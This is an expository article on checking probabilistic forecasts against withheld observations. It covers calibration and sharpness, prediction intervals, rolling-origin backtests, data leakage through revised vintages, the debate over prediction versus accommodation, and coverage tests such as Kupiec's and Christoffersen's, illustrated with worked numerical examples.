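# Checking probabilistic forecasts against withheld observations

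## What does it mean to check a forecast against withheld data?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of a future observation, whereas a point forecast gives a single value. The full set of probabilities is the *predictive distribution*. Besher, Pathak and colleagues note in *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of the field, that health authorities planning hospital capacity, power-grid operators and financial risk managers all need probabilistic forecasts. To check a forecasting procedure, an analyst fits it to part of a record, uses it to predict the rest, and compares the predictions with what happened. The observations kept out of the fitting are *withheld*. Predictions for them are *out-of-sample*, and predictions for data used in the fitting are *in-sample*.

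Analysts withhold data because a model that fits past data closely may still forecast poorly. A curve with as many adjustable parameters as there are data points can pass through every point and still predict the next one badly. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes a fitted model's residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values, from forecast errors, because the analyst chose the parameters using those same data. Out-of-sample forecast errors typically have a much larger variance than residuals, partly because the analyst may have picked the wrong model and partly because the process may change. They also tend to grow with the *horizon*, the time between the *forecast origin* (the date at which the available data end) and the outcome.

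### The terms, on ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's noon temperature on ten days, each time with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The numbers are invented.

| Day | Median forecast (°C) | 80% prediction interval | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 11.4 to 16.6 | 15.1 | inside |
| 2 | 16 | 13.4 to 18.6 | 13.9 | inside |
| 3 | 17 | 13.2 to 20.8 | 21.5 | miss, above |
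| 4 | 13 | 9.2 to 16.8 | 12.2 | inside |
| 5 | 12 | 9.4 to 14.6 | 12.7 | inside |
| 6 | 15 | 12.4 to 17.6 | 17.0 | inside |
| 7 | 18 | 15.4 to 20.6 | 14.8 | miss, below |
| 8 | 19 | 15.2 to 22.8 | 20.3 | inside |
| 9 | 16 | 12.2 to 19.8 | 19.1 | inside |
| 10 | 14 | 11.4 to 16.6 | 17.3 | miss, above |

The predictive distribution for day 1 is centred at 14°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. Its *cumulative distribution function*, F, gives the probability that the temperature will be at or below a given value x, so F(14) is 0.50 and F(16) is 0.84. The inverse of F converts a probability to a temperature, called a *quantile*. The 0.9 quantile is 16.6°C because 90% of the forecast probability lies at or below that value.

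A *central prediction interval* runs between two quantiles, with equal probability below the lower one and above the upper one. The 80% interval for day 1 goes from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile. If α is the total probability outside the interval, the interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, so a 95% interval needs the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. Many real forecasts are just a list of quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and eleven central intervals, or 23 quantiles, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues describe in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020).

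The *nominal coverage* of the intervals in the table is 80%. Their *empirical coverage*, the share of outcomes they contained, is seven in ten, or 70%. Where the misses fall also matters. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, count a central interval as calibrated only if outcomes fall below it and above it with probability α/2 each (10% for an 80% interval). *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a paper on forecast-scoring software, favours checking quantiles because examining the two ends separately helps to locate a fault. In the table, one outcome in ten lies below the 0.1 quantile, as expected. Eight lie below the 0.9 quantile instead of the expected nine, so the whole shortfall is at the warm end.

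*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) call a forecast calibrated if nobody could tell the observation from a random draw from the predictive distribution. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. A forecaster can therefore measure sharpness before the outcomes occur.

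A forecast can be calibrated without being sharp. A rival who knows only the usual range for the season could issue the interval from 12.5 to 20.5°C every day. It would contain eight of the ten outcomes, with one miss on each side, so its coverage would be exactly right. But it would be 8 degrees wide, against an average of about 6.2 for the forecaster in the table, and it wouldn't distinguish warm days from cold ones. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) reports a more extreme real case, in which a Gaussian-process model reached 100% coverage on Belgian data with 95% intervals too wide to be of practical use for policy. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set the forecaster the goal of making predictive distributions as sharp as possible *subject to* calibration, and the 2026 survey by Besher and colleagues still treats calibration and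 sharpness as the two properties that govern forecast quality.

### An interval for an observation, an interval for a parameter

A prediction interval is a range for a value that has yet to occur, while a confidence interval is a range for a parameter, a fixed but unknown number such as the long-run mean of a process. The two are easy to confuse, and some textbooks use one name for both.

A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. For 100 independent measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 1.96 × 2/√100, or about 0.39, on either side of the sample average. The 95% prediction interval for the next measurement extends 1.96 × 2 × √(1 + 1/100), or about 3.94. With 10,000 measurements, the confidence interval shrinks to about 0.04 on either side, but the prediction interval barely narrows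 because more data don't reduce the scatter of individual values. If used as a forecast, the confidence interval from 100 measurements would contain the next measurement only about 15% of the time.

Only the prediction interval can be checked directly, because the mean is never among the withheld observations. The British statistician Philip Dawid based much of his work on this difference. Speaking to Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he asked what the point was of inferences about an unknown mean if nobody could ever find out whether they were right. He preferred to "make statements which we can actually be tested on".

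### Why one outcome settles little and a series can settle more

The outcome on day 7 fell below its interval, but this does not refute the forecast, which gave a 20% probability to a miss. Strictly, a single outcome contradicts a forecast only if the forecast gave it probability zero. An outcome with a nonzero probability can still favour one forecast over another. If one forecaster gave 1% to an event that then occurred and another gave 30%, the event favours the second by thirty to one. To reject a forecast without comparing it to another, statisticians need a further convention, Cournot's principle, under which an event of very small probability, specified in advance, should not happen in a single trial. The event must be specified in advance because almost any outcome looks improbable when described in enough detail.

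Evidence about the quality of election forecasts can accumulate very slowly. Some prominent forecasts gave Hillary Clinton about a 90% chance of winning the US presidency in 2016, and she lost, as one in ten such favourites should. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. After one election, a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time has a 37.5% chance of having a better record than a coin-flipper and a 12.5% chance of having a worse one. The chance of having a better record doesn't pass 95% until 24 elections, or 96 years, have gone by. It would take 2,588 years to tell a perfectly calibrated forecaster who states 89% from a rival who states 85%.

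Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has worked on such forecasts himself, accepted part of this in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He objected that Grimmer and colleagues had reduced each election to a win or a loss when they compared forecasts with coin-flipping. Forecasters also predict the margin, which can land far outside a predictive distribution even when the favourite wins. He argued that the data are enough to discard badly overconfident forecasts, such as those that gave Clinton a 99% chance, but not to choose among reasonable ones. This seems the better reading, because coin-flipping is easy to beat once margins count, and the figure of 2,588 years concerns two forecasts so alike that few users would care which they had.

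It would be tempting to lengthen the series by counting fifty states in place of one country. Grimmer and colleagues show why this helps less than it appears to. If a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and the successes within one election have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance of a single success or failure. More states shrink the first term and leave the second untouched. With ρ = 0.5, fifty states in one election carry about as much information as two independent contests.

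A long series of separate outcomes can provide evidence that forecasts are miscalibrated. If the intervals in the table are calibrated and the misses are independent, seven or fewer hits in ten will occur about 32% of the time, so 70% coverage over ten days is only weak evidence of miscalibration. The same coverage over a hundred days is much stronger evidence, because seventy or fewer hits will occur about 1% of the time.

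Forecasts issued one step ahead can be checked even when the events are not independent. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, consider a forecaster who gives a probability pᵢ for each event in turn, with xᵢ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. They require the average of xᵢ − pᵢ to approach zero as the series grows. If the forecaster knows the true process and uses its probabilities given everything observed so far, this happens with probability one, however strongly the events depend on one another. The same holds for a subset of occasions, such as all days following rain, if the rule for choosing them uses only past information. An average that stays away from zero over a long run is therefore strong evidence against the forecasts.

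Some forecasters do well by this standard. Davis, in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), reproduces an example of Dawid's in which a Chicago forecaster issued 2,820 twelve-hour weather forecasts between 1972 and 1976. Among forecasts that gave the same probability, the event occurred with a frequency close to that probability.

### The prequential principle

The Chicago comparison does not depend on how the forecaster arrived at the numbers. Dawid made this a principle. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he set out the prequential approach to statistics, a name that joins "predictive" or "probabilistic" to "sequential". The *prequential principle* holds that one should judge forecasts only on the pairs of forecast and outcome, whatever produced them. In his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid calls this a black-box view,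 which considers neither the truth or beauty of the underlying theory nor what the system might have predicted had events gone differently. He also requires "no peeping", meaning that the forecaster must commit to each forecast before seeing the outcome.

Suppose a model of daily rain gives, before any data arrive, a 30% chance of rain on the fifth day. After four wet days, the model's probability has risen to 60%, and the forecaster issues that as the forecast. Comparing the fifth day's weather with the 30% would violate the principle, because the 30% averages over histories that never took place. Dawid and Vovk point out that an ordinary significance level can have the same defect. It is the probability, under the model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and it can depend on forecasts for sequences of events that did not occur. They also show that for many useful tests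 this dependence fades as the series grows, so the forecasts and outcomes are enough to carry out the test.

Dawid has become modest about the idea, calling it "a rather vague principle" in the 2023 interview and doubting that it affected what most people do. It still clearly implies that two procedures issuing identical forecasts for the same outcomes should get the same marks, even if one is a physical theory and the other is guesswork.

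### Calibration, comparison and the model

Three questions are easy to run together here. Is the forecast calibrated? Is it better than a rival? Is the model behind it adequate?

Calibration is how well one forecaster's probabilities match the outcomes. Coverage measures part of this match, and PIT values, which record where each outcome fell within its predictive distribution, measure more of it.

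Comparing forecasters requires a different tool, as the seasonal rival with its perfect coverage shows. The usual tool is a scoring rule, which assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. The analyst averages these numbers to rank the forecasters. The top-ranked forecaster can still be miscalibrated if the others are worse. In trials of many methods, Besher and colleagues found that a different model could be best on each of calibration, sharpness and accuracy.

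The adequacy of a model is further removed from the forecasts. Sometimes there is no model, since the weather forecaster may work by judgment. Chatfield separates a forecasting *method*, a rule for computing predictions, from a *model*, a mathematical description of the process. Where there is a model, it can be wrong and still forecast well, as an example in Dawid's slides shows. Every value in a series has mean μ and variance σ², and any two values have the same positive correlation ρ. We can picture this as a single random shift shared by the whole series, plus independent noise. Suppose μ is 10, σ² is 4, ρ is 0.5, and the shift happens to be +2. The data then scatter around 12 with a variance of 2. An analyst who treats them as independent draws will estimate a mean of 12, a variance of 2 and a correlation of zero. All three estimates are wrong, and more data from the series will not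 correct them, but the resulting forecasts of the next value are nearly perfect.

Whether the error matters depends on the model's use. Davis recommends asking whether a model has met the objective it was built for, and the analyst's model has met the objective of predicting the next value in this series. It would fail for a second series with a fresh random shift, because the right forecast there has mean 10 and variance 4, while the analyst's has mean 12 and variance 2. Such failures matter to people who want a model to explain a process or to extrapolate far beyond the record. They often simulate artificial histories, called replicate trajectories, from the fitted model and check whether the real history looks like one of them. This tests the model itself, including what it implies about histories that never happened. Dawid's principle excludes that evidence from an assessment of the forecasts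 alone.

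## Which observations should be withheld, and why?

Withholding data makes parameter estimates less precise, because the model is fitted to a shorter record. Analysts still withhold data because in-sample errors understate forecast errors, by an amount they can calculate for a simple model.

### Why in-sample errors are too small

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of p inputs. The analyst has n observations and chooses the p weights, or coefficients, by least squares, meaning that they make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. Suppose that the linear form is correct and that each outcome also contains independent, normally distributed noise with variance v. If the analyst knew the true coefficients, the expected squared error would be v on old and new data alike. With estimated coefficients, it is

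- v(1 − p/n) for the data used in the fitting, and
- v(1 + p/n) for new outcomes at the same inputs.

Each observation pulls its own fitted value towards itself, so the fitted values follow some of the noise. This brings them closer to the old outcomes and takes them further from new ones, which contain different noise. For least squares, the gap between the two expected mean squared errors is exactly 2vp/n, where v is the noise variance, p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) starts from this result. Statisticians call the gap *optimism*, a term that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces to a 1986 paper by Bradley Efron.

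With 20 observations and 5 coefficients, the expected squared error is 0.75v in-sample and 1.25v for new outcomes. An analyst who takes 0.75v as the variance of the forecast errors will draw a 95% interval that extends 1.96 × √(0.75v), or 1.70√v, on either side of the forecast. But the new errors have a standard deviation of √(1.25v), or 1.12√v, so the interval extends only 1.52 standard deviations each way. If we ignore sampling error in the variance estimate, the interval will contain about 87% of new outcomes instead of 95%, although its coverage of the original 20 observations will look about right.

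Forecasts are slightly worse at new inputs. If these inputs are fresh draws from a normal distribution, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula adds v(p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error. Here that is 0.11v, which brings the total to 1.36v and lowers coverage to about 86%.

Statisticians often add 2vp/n to the in-sample error instead of withholding observations. But this correction counts only the coefficients in the final equation. If the analyst tried thirty equations and kept the one that fitted best, p does not account for the search. The correction also does not allow for a change in the process after the record ends, and it is of little use for some machine-learning models. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) discusses models that fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well. Their residuals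 are all zero, so an interval based on those residuals would have zero width.

### Splitting a record in time

The simplest design is a single split, also called fixed-origin evaluation. With forty years of data, an analyst might fit a model to years 1 to 30 and forecast years 31 to 40, so that all ten forecasts start from the same origin, year 30. If a deep recession begins in year 31, all ten outcomes may fall below their forecast intervals. Those misses would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because they share a cause.

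In *rolling-origin evaluation*, the analyst moves the forecast origin forward and repeats the test. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) defines the procedure by an initial window, a step and a horizon. The table shows this procedure for the forty-year record, with an initial window of twenty years and a step and horizon of five years each.

| Forecast origin | Expanding window: fit to | Fixed window: fit to | Forecast |
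|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 20 | Years 1–20 | Years 1–20 | Years 21–25 |
| End of year 25 | Years 1–25 | Years 6–25 | Years 26–30 |
| End of year 30 | Years 1–30 | Years 11–30 | Years 31–35 |
| End of year 35 | Years 1–35 | Years 16–35 | Years 36–40 |

An expanding window keeps all the earlier data. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer it, especially for short series. A fixed window drops the oldest data at each step, which helps if the process has changed so much that the old data are misleading. Either way, the analyst tests a procedure under several sets of conditions. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) gives seasonal patterns, trends and anomalies as examples of what a single test period might miss.

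Moving the forecast origin in shorter steps produces more forecasts but not proportionately more evidence. If the origin moves one year at a time and the horizon stays at five years, a shock in year 27 affects the errors of forecasts from several origins. Some designs leave a gap between the fitted data and the test data. One in *Personalized Online Machine Learning* (2021) fits to 15 time points, skips 5 and tests on the next 10. A gap is useful when neighbouring observations are closely related, or when the latest figures would not yet have reached a real forecaster.

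### Why random splits mislead

For data without a time order, such as photographs to be classified, analysts usually choose the withheld cases at random. In a time series, a random split leaves the training data with observations from just before and just after most withheld ones, and no forecaster could have had the later ones.

Withholding values at random is a fair test of filling gaps in a record, which is much easier than forecasting. In a random walk, for example, each value equals the last one plus independent noise with variance v. If the analyst withholds one value at random, the best guess is the average of its two neighbours, and the error has variance v/2. A forecast ten steps ahead has an error variance of 10v, twenty times as large. If the analyst used the errors from the withheld values to build 95% intervals for that forecast, the intervals would contain the true value only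 about 34% of the time.

### How much to withhold

A later split leaves more data for fitting and fewer outcomes for the test. In the regression above, raising the number of fitted observations from 20 to 30 lowers the expected squared error at the same inputs from 1.25v to 1.17v. Testing a procedure fitted to the smaller sample therefore slightly understates how well it will do once the analyst refits it to all the data. But ten outcomes are too few to distinguish 80% coverage from 70%, as the temperature forecasts showed. The forecast horizon also limits the choice, since testing thirty-year forecasts requires withholding at least thirty years of data.

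Leonard Tashman complained in 2000 that researchers had not formally analysed the choice of how to split the data, which made studies of forecast accuracy hard to replicate and compare. An analyst can also try several splits and report the most favourable. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi (2011) propose computing a forecast test for a range of window sizes and summarising the results, so that the conclusion does not depend on a single window size.

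### Forecasts registered before the outcome

The strictest design is to record a forecast before the outcome exists, which guarantees that the forecaster obeys Dawid's "no peeping" rule. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub worked this way, and so does the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose respondents submit economic forecasts in the middle of each quarter.

The drawback is that a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check, by which time its author may have abandoned the model. Most evidence about long-range forecasting therefore comes from backtests, in which an analyst uses a present-day procedure to forecast from an earlier date. Backtests are reliable only if the analyst keeps out information from after that date.

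### How later information leaks in

Revised data may contain information that was not available at the forecast date. Croushore and Stark report in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* that the US government revised its data on gross domestic product in October 1999, and that the new series showed faster growth over the previous decade than the old one. A backtest from 1995 that uses the new series gives the model numbers that no forecaster had then.

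Economists deal with this by collecting *vintages*, snapshots of the data as they stood on a given date. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) assembled quarterly vintages of US data going back to November 1965. The August 1968 vintage contains output up to the second quarter of 1968, with the values published at the time. Revisions can be large. Business investment in the first half of the 1990s grew by 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage but by 2.7% in the 1999 vintage, largely because the government had adopted a new method of adjusting for prices, which mattered most for computers.

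Croushore and Stark then tested how much data vintages affect a forecast. They fitted a model to the data known in November 1965, predicting output growth from its values in the previous four quarters, and used it to forecast average growth over the next four quarters. They repeated this one quarter at a time, first with the vintage available at each forecast origin and then with the August 1999 data throughout. The table gives the root-mean-square forecast error in percentage points for three choices of which figures to count as the outcome.

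| Figures counted as the outcome | Fitted to real-time vintages | Fitted to August 1999 data |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 data | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Data one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last data before a comprehensive revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

The revised data gave the model no advantage. The definition of the outcome mattered far more than the data used for fitting, so even a registered forecast should state which data release will define the outcome. Croushore and Stark suspected that their result would not hold for other kinds of model. They cite earlier work by Diebold and Rudebusch, in which an index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse in real time than it did after revision. Stark and Croushore later found, in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002), that forecast errors can look "deceptively lower" with the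 latest data. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* offers free downloads of US data vintages and adds new ones every month.

An analyst's knowledge is harder to remove. Someone who builds a model of bank losses today knows about the crash of 2008, and so may allow for extreme losses. Fitting the model only to data before 2007 keeps the crash from affecting the parameter estimates, but not the choice of model. Leakage can also occur when an analyst rescales or smooths the whole series before splitting it. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that rolling-origin designs need particular care, because each test period joins the fitting data at the next step. If a model was pretrained on a large collection of series, that collection may also include the test period.

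Reusing one test period to compare procedures tends to make the winner look better than it is, even if every split is clean. Suppose an analyst compares twenty equally good procedures whose measured errors vary independently by chance, following a normal distribution. On average, the apparent winner will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Rival procedures usually make similar errors, which reduces the bias without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's discussion of the same problem in a study of child-rearing. The researchers compared so many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting, that some high correlations were likely to appear by chance.

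The usual remedy is to divide the record into three parts. The analyst fits the candidate models to the earliest part, chooses among them on a middle part called the validation set, and uses the last part once, for the final test. If the analyst changes the model because of a poor result on that test, the last part has become another validation set.

### Does prediction support a theory more than accommodation?

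Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a theory gains more support from data it predicted than from data it was built to fit. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if its author designed it to fit them, and *predicts* them if it fits without having been designed to. Timing does not matter under this definition. Astronomers knew of the drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but the theory can still count as predicting the drift because Einstein seemingly did not use it to construct the theory. Likewise, a backtest can count as a prediction of past events, provided that those events did not influence the model.

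In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason provides the extra support.

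Patrick Maher argues for prediction with a thought experiment. One person records the results of 99 coin tosses, then adds a guess of heads for the hundredth. Another writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. The two lists are identical, yet most people would trust the final guess only from the person who wrote the list in advance. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, because guessing would get all 99 right with a probability of only 1 in 2⁹⁹.

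Colin Howson gave an opposing example in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, yet the data support it well. So accommodation can't be worthless in itself, and many philosophers now defend only *weak predictivism*, the view that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue in a theory.

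Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that this virtue is the absence of overfitting. Because data contain noise, even a good theory will not fit them perfectly. A theorist who has all the data can keep adjusting a theory until it fits too well. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on an initial part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on everything. Annie may have overfitted the later data, but Penny could not have, since she did not use them. Penny's accurate predictions are also evidence that she did not overfit the earlier part.

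Hitchcock and Sober count Penny's success in her favour when the theories or the methods behind them are unknown. It does not matter who predicted what if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if one can calculate and compare their scores. The scores measure expected predictive accuracy with a form of the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability a model's best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracts k, the number of adjustable parameters. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the 2vp/n correction in regression.

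Howson, following Keynes, attributes the apparent advantage to prior probability. Suppose two theories are equally probable at first. One implies a certain observation, and the other has a free parameter that its supporters set to match the observation. The adjusted version makes a more specific claim than the theory it came from, so it cannot be more probable than that theory and is usually less probable. After the observation, the theory that predicted it is therefore at least as probable as the adjusted one, regardless of the order of events. Hitchcock and Sober can accept this, because they also disregard the history when the theories are fully known.

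Dellsén identifies an advantage for Annie. A scientist already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to manipulate the data that will test it. Nobody could have falsified data to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. This matters less for most forecasts, because someone other than the forecaster, such as a statistics office, records the outcome.

Hitchcock and Sober's argument bears most directly on forecasting. They take no position on how often a theory's history is informative, but for published forecasts it often will be, because readers seldom learn how many models the forecaster tried and discarded. The value of k in the final equation excludes the discarded models. Good performance on data the forecaster never consulted is evidence that the search did not produce an overfitted model, even if readers don't know how long the search was.

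## How is the coverage of intervals and quantiles judged?

Once the withheld outcomes are in, the simplest check is to count the misses. Suppose an analyst has n prediction intervals with nominal coverage 1 − α. If the forecasts are right, each outcome has a probability α of missing its interval. If the misses are also independent of one another, their number X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) αˣ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

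where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n outcomes miss. For 100 nominal 95% intervals, the expected number of misses is 5 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. Twelve misses would be surprising, since correct forecasts produce twelve or more only about 0.4% of the time.

### Kupiec's test

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, made this comparison with a likelihood ratio. If the true miss rate is q, a particular series with x misses and n − x hits has probability qˣ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ. (A hit here is an outcome inside its interval. Many papers on bank risk use the word the other way round, for a loss beyond the forecast.) The probability is highest when q equals the observed share of misses, x/n. Kupiec's statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio between this highest value and the value at q = α:

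LR = 2[x ln((x/n)/α) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − α))].

The statistic is zero when the share of misses equals α, and it grows as the share moves away from α in either direction. If the forecasts are right and n is large, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable), so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

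For 12 misses in 100 nominal 95% intervals,

LR = 2[12 ln(0.12/0.05) + 88 ln(0.88/0.95)] = 2[10.51 − 6.74] ≈ 7.5,

which has a p-value of about 0.006. Before doubling, the logarithm is 3.77, so the observed series is about 43 times as probable with a miss rate of 12% as with one of 5%.

The chi-squared approximation can mislead when misses are rare. If 250 intervals with a nominal miss rate of 1% produce no misses, the likelihood-ratio statistic is −500 ln 0.99, or 5.03, and the p-value is 0.025. But correct forecasts produce no misses in 8.1% of such series. An analyst who rejects whenever the statistic exceeds 3.84 will reject at zero misses and at seven or more, which means rejecting correct forecasts 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Using the binomial probabilities directly is better for testing the count alone. The likelihood ratio is more useful as a starting point for tests of whether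 misses cluster.

### How weak small samples are

With 20 nominal 90% intervals, the expected number of hits is 18. An analyst who rejects the forecasts at 15 hits or fewer will reject correct ones about 4% of the time. If the true coverage is only 80%, the analyst will reject the forecasts about 37% of the time, so a forecaster whose intervals miss twice as often as stated will usually pass. The table compares this rule with one for 100 intervals that has nearly the same false-alarm rate.

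| True coverage | Chance of rejection: 20 intervals, 15 hits or fewer | Chance of rejection: 100 intervals, 84 hits or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 4% | 4% |
| 85% | 17% | 43% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
| 70% | 76% | over 99% |

Passing the test with 20 intervals is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Even if 18 of the 20 contain the observed value, exactly the expected number, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 68% to 99%. Analysts should report this range with the test result because it shows how much miscalibration the data cannot rule out.

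### Why each quantile needs its own check

A central interval can have the right coverage because errors at its two ends cancel. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster's predictive distributions are also normal but are centred 0.5 too high and are 12% too wide. The 90% intervals will contain 90% of the outcomes, with 9% falling below and 1% above. Other central intervals will also have nearly the right coverage, with the 50% intervals containing about 50% of the outcomes and the 80% intervals about 80%.

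The individual quantiles reveal the error:

| Predictive quantile | Share of outcomes below it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 99% |

A *quantile coverage plot* shows the same comparison as a curve, with the nominal level of each quantile on the horizontal axis and the share of outcomes that fell below it on the vertical axis. For calibrated forecasts, the points lie near the diagonal. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* interprets the main departures from the diagonal as follows.

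| Curve | Fault |
|---|---|
| Above the diagonal throughout | Forecasts too high |
| Below the diagonal throughout | Forecasts too low |
| Above it at low levels, below it at high levels | Distributions too narrow |
| Below it at low levels, above it at high levels | Distributions too wide |

The example forecaster's curve would lie above the diagonal throughout, but a curve of interval coverage would lie almost on the diagonal and would not show the problem.

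The points also deviate from the diagonal by chance. With n independent forecasts, the share of outcomes below the quantile at level τ has a standard error of √(τ(1 − τ)/n). For 50 forecasts, a 95% band around the diagonal extends about 14 percentage points either way at the median and about 6 at the 0.05 quantile. Neighbouring points tend to deviate in the same direction, because an outcome below the 0.1 quantile is also below the 0.2 quantile. A long stretch of the curve on one side of the diagonal is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks.

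Suppose that 100 forecasts from this forecaster give 9 outcomes below the 90% interval and 1 above it. Kupiec's statistic for the interval is exactly zero. But if a miss were equally likely at each end, ten misses would split as unevenly as nine to one only about 2% of the time. An analyst can also test all three regions at once with Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected:

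(9 − 5)²/5 + (90 − 90)²/90 + (1 − 5)²/5 = 6.4.

Three regions give two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.04. Wallis (2001) recast likelihood-ratio tests of interval forecasts in this form and considered their exact distributions in small samples.

A single combined test also avoids the extra false rejections that come from testing many quantiles separately. An analyst who tests all 23 quantiles of a COVID-19 Forecast Hub submission at the 5% level should expect about one rejection even if the forecasts are perfect.

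Using several quantiles can make it easier to detect a bad model, though the gain may be small. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, examined *value-at-risk*, the quantile forecast that banks use for trading losses. A bank's 1% value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days. Campbell simulated a year of daily profits with changing volatility and applied Pearson's test to four regions, divided at the 1%, 5% and 10% quantiles. Pearson's test detected a model that assumed constant volatility in 33.3% of simulations, compared with 25.5% for Kupiec's test at the 1% quantile. For *historical simulation*, which takes its quantiles from the past year's profits and losses, the detection rates were 14.8% for Pearson's test and 11.8% for Kupiec's. Campbell also noted that a model built to describe extreme losses may describe moderate ones badly, so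 an analyst who includes moderate losses may reject the model for a fault that does not affect its purpose. The regions should therefore match the use of the forecast, and the analyst should choose them before seeing the outcomes.

### Do the misses cluster?

Intervals can have the right overall coverage and still be too narrow when a user most needs them. For example, a 95% interval of constant width might miss 1% of outcomes when a series is calm and 9% when it is volatile. If the series spends half its time in each state, the average miss rate is 5%, as intended, but a user who knows that the series has turned volatile can tell that the interval is too narrow.

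Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work assumed a constant error variance and tested only overall coverage. He proposed a stricter standard, *conditional coverage*, which requires the probability of a miss to be α given everything known at the forecast origin. For forecasts one step ahead, this means that misses are independent and each occurs with probability α.

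His independence test checks whether a miss is more or less likely just after another miss than after a hit. Suppose the twelve misses in the earlier example came from a series of 101 forecasts that began with a hit, which gives 100 transitions from one outcome to the next.

| | Next outcome a hit | Next outcome a miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| After a miss | 6 | 6 | 12 |
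| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The miss rate is 6/88, or 6.8%, after a hit and 6/12, or 50%, after a miss. If the misses were independent, only about 1.4 of the 100 transitions would be expected to go from miss to miss. The test compares two descriptions of the series. One is a *first-order Markov* process, in which the probability of a miss depends only on whether the previous outcome was a miss. The other has a single miss rate of 12% throughout. The logarithms of the probabilities they give to the observed transitions are

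- Markov: 82 ln(82/88) + 6 ln(6/88) + 6 ln(6/12) + 6 ln(6/12) = −30.22
- single rate: 88 ln 0.88 + 12 ln 0.12 = −36.69.

Twice the difference is about 12.9. Under independence, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.0003.

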